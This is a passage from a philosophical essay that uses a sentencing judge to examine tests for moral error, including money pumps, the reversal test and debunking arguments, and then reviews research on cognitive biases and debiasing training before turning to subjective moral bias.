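Suppose the judge is sentencing a fraudster. She prefers prison to unpaid work, because the fraud was serious. She prefers unpaid work to a fine, because he is rich and would hardly notice a fine. But she prefers a fine to prison, because a fine would let him keep his job and repay his victims. If she has sent him to prison, she will want to call him back and fine him instead. She will then want to replace the fine with unpaid work, and the unpaid work with prison. If each hearing costs the court £500, it will have spent £1,500 on these changes, and he will be back in prison.

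The test requires only her preferences between pairs of options. Even without knowing what the fraudster deserves, she can see that these preferences cannot all fit a single ranking of the three punishments.

However, she can avoid the loss without changing her preferences. Suppose she knows that there will be at most three hearings and that the matter ends as soon as she declines a change. She can foresee that if she replaces the fine with unpaid work, she will then replace the unpaid work with prison, so at the second hearing she is in effect choosing between the fine and prison. She prefers the fine, so she keeps it, having paid for one change that she wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit people who plan ahead, but these need further assumptions.

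The money pump is also an indirect way to find a moral mistake, because wasting the court's money is not the same as treating the fraudster unjustly. The loop itself is what matters for the judge's question, because if punishments can be ranked by how well they fit an offence, at least one of her three comparisons is wrong. A few philosophers deny that "better than" has to be transitive, and on their view the loop might not contain a mistake.

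### The reversal test

A judgement can be consistent with all of an agent's other judgements and still depend too much on habit. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, look for status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They mention a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper, less reliable one, in which most customers in each group preferred to keep the supply they had.

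Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Suppose doctors had a safe and affordable way to raise everyone's intelligence. Some people think the consequences would be bad overall, because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be better. Most of them would presumably say no. They then believe that our present level of intelligence is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. But only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be surprising if ours happened to be one. People who oppose both changes therefore have to explain why the present level is so good. If they can't, they have reason to suspect that they are biased.

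Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations:

- **Evolution:** natural selection may have already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They reply that it selected for reproduction and not for good lives, in conditions where food was scarce and a large brain was expensive to feed.
- **Transition costs:** a change may cost more than it is worth, as a switch to metric units might in the United States. They reply that schools would pay once to rewrite their lessons, while the benefits would be permanent.
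- **Risk:** the change could turn out badly. They reply that it could also turn out better than anyone expects.
- **Person-affecting ethics:** we may have no duty to create people with better lives, or to turn ourselves into different people. They reply that nobody thinks it would be fine to make themselves less intelligent by eating lead paint.

These replies are open to dispute, so Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test. A poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems clear that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Putting more poison in the water to prevent this seems absurd. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is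 good for these people to end up more intelligent, it would also be good for us to take the therapy now, without any poison. Someone who accepts both steps has already taken account of transition costs and risk.

One weakness of the argument is that people may refuse to poison the water because they object to poisoning people, not because they value greater intelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ in ways unrelated to consequences, and they limit their conclusion to consequences. They also say that the first version of the test is less conclusive for large changes, and that people can sometimes pass it. If someone proposed making everyone four inches taller, for example, we could answer that our clothes and buildings suit our present height and that extra height would bring no obvious benefit.

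The judge could apply the test to her usual term of twelve months for a first burglary. She thinks thirteen months would be too harsh and eleven too lenient. That belief would be suspicious if she had inherited the figure from her predecessor, but she would also hold it if twelve months were the right term and she had worked it out carefully. Bostrom and Ord's argument from the rarity of local optima is strong for something like intelligence, which nobody has chosen for its effects on society. It is much weaker for something that people have tried to get right, so the judge needs to find out where the twelve months came from.

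### Where a belief came from

The general form of a debunking argument has two premises, that a belief comes from a certain process and that this process does not track the truth about the subject. The conclusion is that the belief is probably mistaken, or at least that its holder should be less confident in it.

Suppose the judge learned from an older colleague to reduce sentences for remorse. She then discovers that he did it only because the prospect of a shorter sentence persuaded people to plead guilty, which let him go home early. His reasons had nothing to do with what offenders deserve. If his example is her only reason for her view, she should be much less sure of it, though he may have chosen the right policy by luck.

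How much evidence of this kind she needs depends on which principle she follows. Vavova distinguishes two:

1. If you have no good reason to think that your belief is true, you cannot rationally keep it.
2. If you have good reason to think that your belief is mistaken, you cannot rationally keep it.

A "good reason" has to be independent of the beliefs in question. Vavova compares the first principle to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent, and argues that it would undermine nearly everything we believe. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we have nothing left to check them with. Someone who wants to debunk particular beliefs should therefore rely on the second principle and produce evidence of a mistake. On this view, the judge cannot ignore evidence that she got a sentence wrong, but she does not have to prove that each of her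 sentences is right.

### Judging a process by its results

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, bases debunking on a process's truth ratio, which is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. If we know this ratio, we can use it to estimate how likely another belief it produces is to be true.

Sinhababu suggests two ways to assess, without an answer key, how reliably a process produces true moral beliefs. The first is to count the true beliefs that the same process has produced about other subjects. In his example, Ed knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investments and love. Ed has also paid a company to freeze his head after he dies, and his friends say that his hope of revival is wishful thinking too. He answers that wishful thinking has never been wrong about frozen heads. This is a poor defence, because an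 unreliable process does not become reliable when it is applied to a new subject.

For a moral example, Sinhababu turns to large numbers. People are bad at comparing them, and often put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line. In one study, three groups of people were asked how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill:

| Number of birds | Typical offer |
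|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

If the same bad process produced both results, we should distrust our moral judgements about very large harms. But we also have to assume that the number of birds should affect the offer. Someone who gives $80 as a gesture of support for wildlife may not have misjudged anything.

The second method is to look for contradictions. If a process leads half of the people who use it to believe that genocide is permissible and the other half to believe that it is not, then half of those beliefs are false, whichever side is right. The process is then no more reliable than tossing a coin. Sinhababu adds that we should also distrust beliefs from this process that everyone shares, because nothing suggests that the process is more reliable when people agree.

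Other evidence can make the right level of confidence differ from the truth ratio. Sinhababu describes an urn with 99 red marbles and one green one, in a room so dim that you see colours correctly only 90% of the time. In a thousand draws, you would get about 10 green marbles and 990 red ones. About 9 of the green marbles and 99 of the red ones would look green. Only 9 of those 108 marbles would be green, so if you draw a marble that looks green, you should be about 8% confident that it is, not 90%. Similarly, even if the judge's instincts are usually reliable, she should doubt one that conflicts with something she has much better grounds to believe.

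The method is weakest where we have to decide what counts as the same process. The judge may be excellent at telling whether a witness is lying, but this is little evidence of how reliably she judges what liars deserve unless both judgments come from the same process. Sinhababu admits that his psychological examples need more evidence and that the inference could fail if moral and nonmoral beliefs differ in some hidden way. But he thinks that people who expect induction to fail for such reasons will usually be wrong.

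### Which judgement to give up

When the judge finds that a burglar's term depends on his victims' fame, she knows something is wrong, but she has several ways to fix it. She could cut the sixteen-month terms to thirteen, raise the thirteen-month terms to sixteen, or change both to another length. She could also decide that fame matters after all. Each option would make her consistent, so she can't use the test to choose between them.

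Catherine Wilson describes the same difficulty for moral theories. If a theory implies that she should torture an innocent person for some great social benefit, and she judges that this would be wrong, she can give up either the judgement or the theory. She calls this "a dilemma without a formal solution", meaning that no rule of logic will settle which to give up.

The judge can still have reasons to prefer one repair to another. If she is much surer that fame is irrelevant than she is of any particular prison sentence, she should keep that principle and change the sentences. If she also finds that the longest sentences followed angry newspaper articles, she has reason to distrust those sentences most. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment between principles and cases reflective equilibrium. But each of these reasons is itself a judgement that could be wrong.

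### The coherent but cruel agent

An agent can pass all of these tests and still be terribly wrong. One example is Gibbard's Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer. He treats like cases alike, since he will torture any two people who would suffer equally, whether or not they are famous. Nobody can pump money out of him, because he ranks every option by the amount of suffering it produces. He also passes the reversal test, since he thinks more suffering would be better and less would be worse, and so has no attachment to the present amount.

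A debunking argument may not show Caligula his mistake either. Suppose he learns that he got his values from a vicious tutor. We would take this as evidence against them because we think vicious people are poor guides to how to live, but Caligula thinks his tutor was an excellent guide. Sinhababu's method could even count in Caligula's favour if Caligula arrived at his cruelty by the same careful reasoning that makes him a good engineer.

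Wilson explains why agreement among one's own judgements proves little about whether they are correct. She finds that the main moral theories mostly agree with each other and with her own views, for instance about poisoning a political rival. A theory in astronomy passes a serious test when it predicts what we will observe. But a moral theory that predicts Wilson's judgements may only describe what she believes, since another theory could predict Caligula's judgements just as accurately.

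None of this shows that the judge is like Caligula. Vavova points out that in any subject, not only ethics, some sets of beliefs are coherent, stable and mistaken. If this were enough to make us give up our moral beliefs, we would have to give up all our others too. Wilson says she would be baffled by a sceptic who suggested that poisoning a rival might be good and caring for a disabled wife bad. The judge can reasonably go on believing that cruelty is wrong, but she cannot support this belief by pointing out that her views are consistent, because Caligula could say the same of his.

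### Why evidence of error needs moral assumptions

The most ambitious debunking argument is about evolution. Sharon Street and others argue that natural selection has deeply influenced our values, and that it favours values that help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they are correct. Charles Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If moral truths do not depend on what we think, evolution could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence, so our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

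The obvious reply to the debunker is that evolution led us to avoid pain and care for our children, and that these are good things to do. Street rejects this as begging the question because it relies on the beliefs under suspicion. Vavova agrees that something is wrong with the reply, but points out that the debunker faces the same restriction. To show that evolution has probably misled us, the debunker has to show that the moral truth differs from the beliefs that help our genes spread. We find this plausible because of cases such as racism. Distrusting people who looked different may once have been useful, and we think it is wrong to discriminate against them. But that is a moral belief, and the debunker has asked us to set all of those aside. If morality could be about anything at all, we cannot say that evolution has led us away from it.

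Vavova presents this as a dilemma in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. If we are allowed to use some moral assumptions, we may have evidence that others of our moral beliefs are wrong, but we can also use those assumptions to correct them. If we are not allowed to use any, we have no evidence that we are wrong. Purely formal assumptions, such as that morality is about right and wrong, are not enough, because we cannot tell from them whether what is right differs from what is evolutionarily advantageous.

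Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, objects that people can learn that they are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. One example is Luke, a child whose disease makes him unable to respond to moral considerations. He hears the word "morality" on television and asks his mother whether he is a good judge of it. When she says no, he gains good evidence that he is unreliable about morality, although he has no idea what it is. Luke's mother does know something about morality, so Koon adds a case in which nobody needs to. If we discovered that aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient, Koon thinks we should stop trusting those instincts. We would only have to suspend judgement about whether obedience is the highest good, not deny it, and give that view no more weight than any other view of what morality might be.

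This is a good objection to the claim that evidence of unreliability always requires substantive moral assumptions. But it relies on a view about how to spread our confidence over the possibilities, since we will think our instincts unreliable only if most of the moralities that might be true differ from what the aliens chose. Even if Koon is right, neither Luke nor the aliens' victims can tell which of their moral judgements are mistaken, or what to replace them with.

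Vavova's rule of thumb is that a debunking argument gets weaker as it gets more ambitious, because it leaves us with less to assess it by. She compares three people who disagree with her about abortion. Anne agrees with her about other moral and political matters, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees about every moral question. Anne's disagreement should worry Vavova most, because the two share enough other views for it to suggest that one of them has made a particular mistake. Vavova and Clarisse share no moral views that they could use to find a mistake.

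If the judge assumed nothing about what people deserve, she would have no grounds for confidence in any of her sentences, or for doubting one in particular. She might notice that two of her judgements contradict each other, or hear from someone she trusts that she is a bad judge, but she could not tell what to change. She had to be sure that fame does not matter before she could discover that she was wrongly punishing people for their victims' fame. She can test that assumption too, but only by relying on other assumptions, so she can never test her whole standard at once.

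## How cognitive biases were discovered, and whether knowing them improved reasoning

Psychologists have already done, on a large scale, something like what the judge wants to do with her files. From about 1970 they found mistakes that careful people had been making all their lives, most of which nobody had named. Like the judge, they had to assume part of a standard first. They assumed rules of logic, probability and consistent choice that almost everyone accepts, and called systematic departures from these rules cognitive biases. Most of these biases are mistakes about facts or means, not about what one ought to do. But their history shows how far people can get in finding unknown mistakes with only part of a standard, and how much it helps to find them.

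### Starting with the experts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began by studying their own colleagues. Their first joint article, published in 1971, was about errors that statistically sophisticated researchers made in casual judgments, as Kahneman recalled in his Nobel lecture. One question in the article described a researcher who had tested a hypothesis on twenty people, found a statistically significant result, and now planned to test ten more. Respondents had to estimate how likely it was that these ten alone would also give a significant result.

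The typical answer was 85%. If the real effect is as large as the first result suggests, the right answer is a little under 50%, because ten people provide much weaker evidence than twenty. Any of the respondents could have worked this out on paper. They knew and accepted the standard, but their intuitive answers did not match it.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 Americans. Two groups each chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble:

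| Group | Certain result | Gamble | Chose the certain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Second (155 people) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do | 22% |

The two groups had the same options, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Yet most people chose the certain outcome when the options were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

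The standard here is that a preference "should not reverse with changes of frame", meaning changes in how someone describes the options. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called this the invariance criterion of rational choice, and the judge used the same idea when she varied the fame of a burglar's victims. It requires very little theory, because nobody has to say which programme is better or how much risk to take with people's lives. The programmes save the same number of people on average, so a rule of maximising lives saved would not choose between them.

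Since each person saw only one version, the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain result in the first version and the gamble in the second. In 2014 the Many Labs replication project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same shift, at roughly half the original size.

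Choosing differently between the two versions is a mistake by this standard only if people understood both versions in the same way. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain result more attractive than "400 people will die". He found no framing effect when the options said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016) that they still found the effect after removing the ambiguity. The misreading may explain some of the original result, but probably not all of it.

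### Linda

The other experiment tests beliefs instead of choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable:

1. Linda is a bank teller.
2. Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

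Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second answer. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If twenty of a thousand women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, at most those twenty are feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction rule behind this perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. The experimenters had to assume that beliefs about one woman should obey the laws of probability, which is slightly more than the disease problem requires, but they did not need to know how probable it is that Linda works in a bank.

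Training in statistics did little to prevent this error. When Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science still ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

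The size of the effect depends on how the question is asked. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that significantly fewer people broke the rule when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. Tversky and Kahneman had already reduced the error by changing the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist. Some people had evidently taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", and on that reading their answer was reasonable, but 57% of participants still made the error with the clearer wording.

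### Who decides what counts as an error

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, denied that experiments like these could show that people are irrational. He argued that we get the norms of reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are good and making them consistent, much as a linguist works out English grammar from what English speakers find acceptable. Speakers may slip when they are tired or confused, but they cannot all be wrong about English grammar, because their underlying competence sets the standard. Cohen thought that, in the same way, if most people give an answer that the experimenter calls wrong, they may have slipped, lacked some mathematics, or understood the question differently, but they cannot be incompetent reasoners.

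Stich and Nisbett (1980) had already attacked a similar view in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Nelson Goodman's claim that a rule of inference is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium with the inferences we accept. They replied that some people would keep bad rules even after careful reflection. One such rule is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin that has landed heads many times is now more likely to land tails. Stich found a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée that taught this as a principle. Coppée had presumably reflected on it, but it was still a bad rule for him to follow.

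Stich and Nisbett suggested that when we call an inference justified, we mean that it fits the considered practice of the people we regard as authorities. On this account, Coppée's rule is unjustified because modern statisticians reject it. But the judge would have to know whom to trust, and she could make a mistake about that too.

Cohen's argument is more persuasive about some norms than others. It seems weak for Linda, because people who understand the conjunction rule generally accept it and see that their answer broke it, so they are failing to meet their own standard. Other norms are less widely accepted. Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the modern theory of decisions under risk came from a logical analysis of games of chance, and that its founders meant it to model an idealised decision maker. Under one of its principles, if two gambles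 pay the same amount in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect which gamble you choose. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people an argument for this principle after they had broken it. Most went on breaking it, so it is much less clear that they were making a mistake.

### Frequencies and narrow norms

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, accepted that reasoning can go wrong but thought that Tversky and Kahneman had judged it by the wrong standard. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he pointed out that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, such as the share of coin flips that land heads. In their view, asking for the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller makes no sense, so no answer can violate a law of probability. Gigerenzer later called standards like the one in the Linda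 problem "narrow norms", because they are applied without regard to the content of a question or to disagreements among statisticians.

Gigerenzer also argued that people reason better about frequencies than about single cases. When Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of answers that broke the conjunction rule fell from 91% to 22%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found a similar improvement in medical problems. In one, people estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. Across fifteen problems of this kind, people reached the right answer by the right method 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with frequencies.

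These results are useful to anyone who wants to reason better, but they do not show that the original answers were correct. If people follow the rule when they think about a hundred women and break it when they think about one, they probably know the rule but sometimes fail to apply it. Tversky and Kahneman had reported the effect of frequencies in their 1983 paper, for a question about heart attacks.

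They had also run a version of the Linda problem that avoids the dispute about single cases. They asked people which statement they would rather bet $10 on, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever that bet wins, and can also win when it loses. Someone who thinks that single events have no probabilities can still see that the feminist bank teller is the worse bet, so the case against choosing it is easier to defend.

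### Errors that stopped counting as errors

Some findings did not hold up under this kind of scrutiny. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) studied the "hot hand" in basketball, the belief that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. They found no reliable sign of it in players' records and concluded that fans and players were seeing patterns in random results. For more than thirty years this was a standard example of a cognitive illusion.

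Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found an error in the calculation. Suppose you flip a fair coin three times, look only at flips that come straight after a head, and write down what share of them are heads. Two of the eight possible sequences (TTT and TTH) contain no such flips. The other six are equally likely:

| Sequence | Share of heads among flips after a head |
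|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | 1/2 |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average of these shares is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. By the same reasoning, a player without a hot hand will, on average, seem to shoot slightly worse after scoring. Players who seemed to shoot equally well were therefore shooting better after scoring than chance would predict. The psychologists who accused fans of misunderstanding probability had missed this subtle bias. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for it, they found substantial evidence of hot hands in the original data. Fans may still exaggerate the effect, but their belief that it exists no longer looks like an error.

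The hot hand involved a mistake in applying the standard, but in other cases critics proposed a different standard. One such case is Peter Wason's selection task, in which people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people choose A and 4, or only A. The logical answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

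Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that choosing the 4 can be sensible if people treat the task like an everyday investigation. Suppose you suspect that a rare mushroom causes a rare rash. You could ask people without the rash whether they ate the mushroom, which is the equivalent of the logical answer, but nearly all of them will say no. You will usually learn more by asking people who have the rash. On this view, people apply a good method for everyday investigation to a puzzle about four cards, and whether that counts as an error depends on what one thinks they were trying to do.

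The disagreement continues. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, list four famous errors, including the conjunction fallacy and failures on Wason's task, and for each they cite studies in which people reasoned well in a different context. They treat a bias as a tendency that may or may not lead to error. An agent who counts her past mistakes faces the same difficulty as these psychologists, because if she revises her standard during the count, some of the judgments she has already corrected may turn out to have been right.

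### Training people out of biases

The disease problem and the Linda problem have held up better than the hot hand, so we can reasonably ask whether people who learn about such errors make fewer of them. Early attempts at training had little success. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training again, with funding from the US intelligence community, which wanted its analysts to reason better. The study compared a thirty-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Players investigated a mystery, made decisions designed to bring out their biases, and then received feedback on how biased they had been.

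One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks), the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances, and the belief that one is less biased than other people. The other covered three further biases, including the reliance on resemblance behind the Linda problem. The sample sizes and average falls in bias scores were:

| Experiment and training | People tested after training | Fall straight after | People tested later | Fall at follow-up |
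|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, game | 160 | 46% | 130 | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First, video | 83 | 19% | 66 | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second, game | 156 | 32% | 126 | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second, video | 82 | 26% | 66 | 19% after 12 weeks |

Psychologists often express such changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. They usually call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The game's overall effects were about 1.7 right after training and 1.1 at follow-up.

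These improvements are impressive, but the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the tests. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because the experimenters assigned people at random to one or the other. In the first experiment, people who watched the video became better at recognising and naming biases than people who played the game, but the players ended up less biased. Knowing an error's name evidently does less to prevent it than making the error and then discovering that one has made it.

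### From the test to a real decision

A student who avoids a bias on a test may still fall for it when nobody has mentioned biases. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested for this in 290 business students in Paris, who played the first game either before or after an apparently unrelated exercise in one of their courses.

In the exercise, which was based on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race. The story and the prize money favoured entering. Two graphs, drawn on different scales, together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that morning's cold. Students who looked only for reasons to race would not compare the graphs.

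Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Decisions did not differ significantly between students who had played it less than two weeks earlier and those who had played it more than six weeks earlier. Playing the game predicted the students' decisions, but their grades and their scores on a test of careful thinking did not.

Sellier and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice. A drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is 19%, the figure now in the abstract on the *Psychological Science* website. More importantly, most of the trained students still chose to race. The students also picked their own training dates, so the better decision makers might have signed up early. To check for this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who trained within three days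 of the exercise, and found a larger difference, 48.0% against 72.7%. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been a better test.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting allows a better test because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections and wars. One team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to look for evidence against their first opinion.

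Mellers and colleagues (2015) scored more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) then examined all four years of forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training scored 6 to 11% better than those who received none.

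This is a small improvement from very little teaching, and it appeared in every year of the tournament. It is also the best evidence that such training helps people reach true beliefs and not merely give the answers psychologists consider correct. But the course combined warnings about bias with general forecasting advice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reducing bias.

### The bias blind spot

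People who know about biases might hope to notice their own. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. "Blind spot" alone is broader and also covers things like the accents that the judge never thought to test.

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligence protects people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to think others are more prone to bias than oneself. In one study, they described several classic biases to 482 undergraduates and asked the students how likely they and other students were to show each one. The students tended to rate others as more prone to the biases, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. People without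 the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same among professionals. The researchers recruited 118 students and 71 analysts who assess the risk of floods, wars and other disasters for a European government, more than half of all such analysts in the country. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their work. But in both groups, people's ratings of their own bias did not correlate with their bias on the test.

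Training can reduce the blind spot. The game in Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment had an effect size of 0.98 immediately afterwards and 0.89 eight weeks later. But a person whose blind spot shrinks has only changed her opinion of herself, perhaps from "I am less biased than most people" to "I am about as biased as most people". She may then be more willing to accept correction, but she has not learned where she is wrong. So the judge learns very little from not feeling biased when she passes a sentence.

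### What the newer evidence adds

By 2021, few researchers had checked whether debiasing lasts. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only twelve articles that measured its effects at least two weeks after the training. Only one tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic setting away from the training. The paper concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing substantially improves real-life decisions.

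Researchers at the University of Queensland have since reviewed 54 randomised experiments with almost 11,000 students. The university's announcement, *Change my mind* (2025), says that training can reverse erroneous thinking. The researchers' own account, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, is more cautious, saying that training can work but that the effects were modest. Games worked better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to feedback, but confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge".

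That last finding is hard to reconcile with the studies in which confirmation bias fell. In the study of risk analysts, the bias fell in both groups after a forty-minute session. But Heerma van Voss and colleagues, like Morewedge and colleagues, compared people with their own earlier scores and had no untrained group, so practice could explain part of the change. Sellier and colleagues had an untrained group but did not assign students to it at random. Randomised comparisons give smaller effects, as I would expect.

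Shorter interventions have also failed. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police investigations with 293 participants, instructed some of them to try to disprove their own theory of a crime. They were no better at judging an innocent suspect than those who weren't instructed. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, some people watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining that readers judge scientific claims too confidently after reading an easy account of them. Those who watched it still judged claims too confidently after reading easy accounts.

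More teaching seems to help. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking course with 284 students in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that nearly everyone accepted it, and then spent the rest of the semester on cases in which people tend to forget it. One rule says that money you cannot get back is no reason to continue with a project. Students rated how good a reason such lost money was, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason):

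| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking students | 5.37 | 1.41 |
| Other students | 5.53 | 5.55 |

That is an effect of 2.01. Bishop and colleagues found effects of 0.91 to 1.42 for rules against three other mistakes: confusing correlation with cause, ignoring other uses of the same resources, and forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The course made no clear difference to the gambler's fallacy, probably because most students already avoided it on the test.

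The improvements lasted on new questions sixteen months later, but only 28 of the trained students took part in that follow-up. Students had also chosen their own courses, only one question tested each rule at each stage, and one of the researchers taught the course. The results show that people can learn to recognise where a familiar rule applies and remember it for a long time. They are weaker evidence about whether the students made better decisions in their own lives.

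These studies suggest that people can learn to make fewer errors of particular kinds, especially if they practise on many examples and see where they went wrong. The gains can last for months and sometimes carry over to new problems. But there is little evidence that they carry over to decisions that matter, and none that training has rid anyone of bias altogether.

### Errors without names

A perfect score on all these tests would not show that someone reasons without error, because researchers can write questions only for biases they have thought of. Pronin and her colleagues named the bias blind spot about thirty years after Tversky and Kahneman began their work, but people already had it in 1971. A psychologist who had avoided every bias known in 1990 could not have inferred that there were no others.

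Training people to avoid known errors may also reduce related errors that nobody has pointed out to them. Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias but taught only three of them in their game. Players also improved on the three untaught forms, with an effect of 0.65 after eight weeks. But the researchers already knew about all six forms, and they could not have measured improvement on one that no one had discovered.

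The judge can take some encouragement from the psychologists, who showed that a community can find mistakes it has no name for, and reduce some of them, without first agreeing on a complete theory of rationality. She could borrow their methods and become a more careful judge. But she cannot infer how many mistakes they missed from the number they found, or how many she has missed from the number she finds in her own files.

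## Whether moral judgement can be corrected in the same way

Psychologists could prove from the laws of probability that people had misjudged Linda, but nobody has a similar proof that people misjudge what a burglar deserves. The philosopher Mark Herman, who has tried to develop moral counterparts of cognitive biases, argues that training people out of moral errors presupposes an account of what a moral error is. In *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies* (2019), he observes that the grounds for calling a judgement a cognitive error are often "unassailable", as when the judgement breaks a law of logic. Calling a judgement a moral error seems to require claims about the moral truth, and he thinks it is a problem for science to rely on such claims.

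### Errors by a person's own standards

Herman's solution is to measure people against their own morality. *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing* sets out his definition and gives the example of Rachael, who believes in treating people of all races equally. If she hadn't known the races of two job applicants, she would have hired Shauntel, who is black. But she relies on an intuition influenced by unconscious bias and hires Katie, who is white. Rachael has frustrated one of her own moral ends, and we can call this an error without knowing which morality is true.

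However, a person's ends may rest on false beliefs. Justine wants murderers to be executed and wrongly believes that Iona is a murderer. Executing Iona would serve Justine's current end, yet it would be strange to say that she makes no error. Herman therefore counts an act as a "subjective moral error" if it frustrates the morally relevant ends of an idealised version of the agent. An idealised Justine would know that Iona is innocent and would not want her dead.

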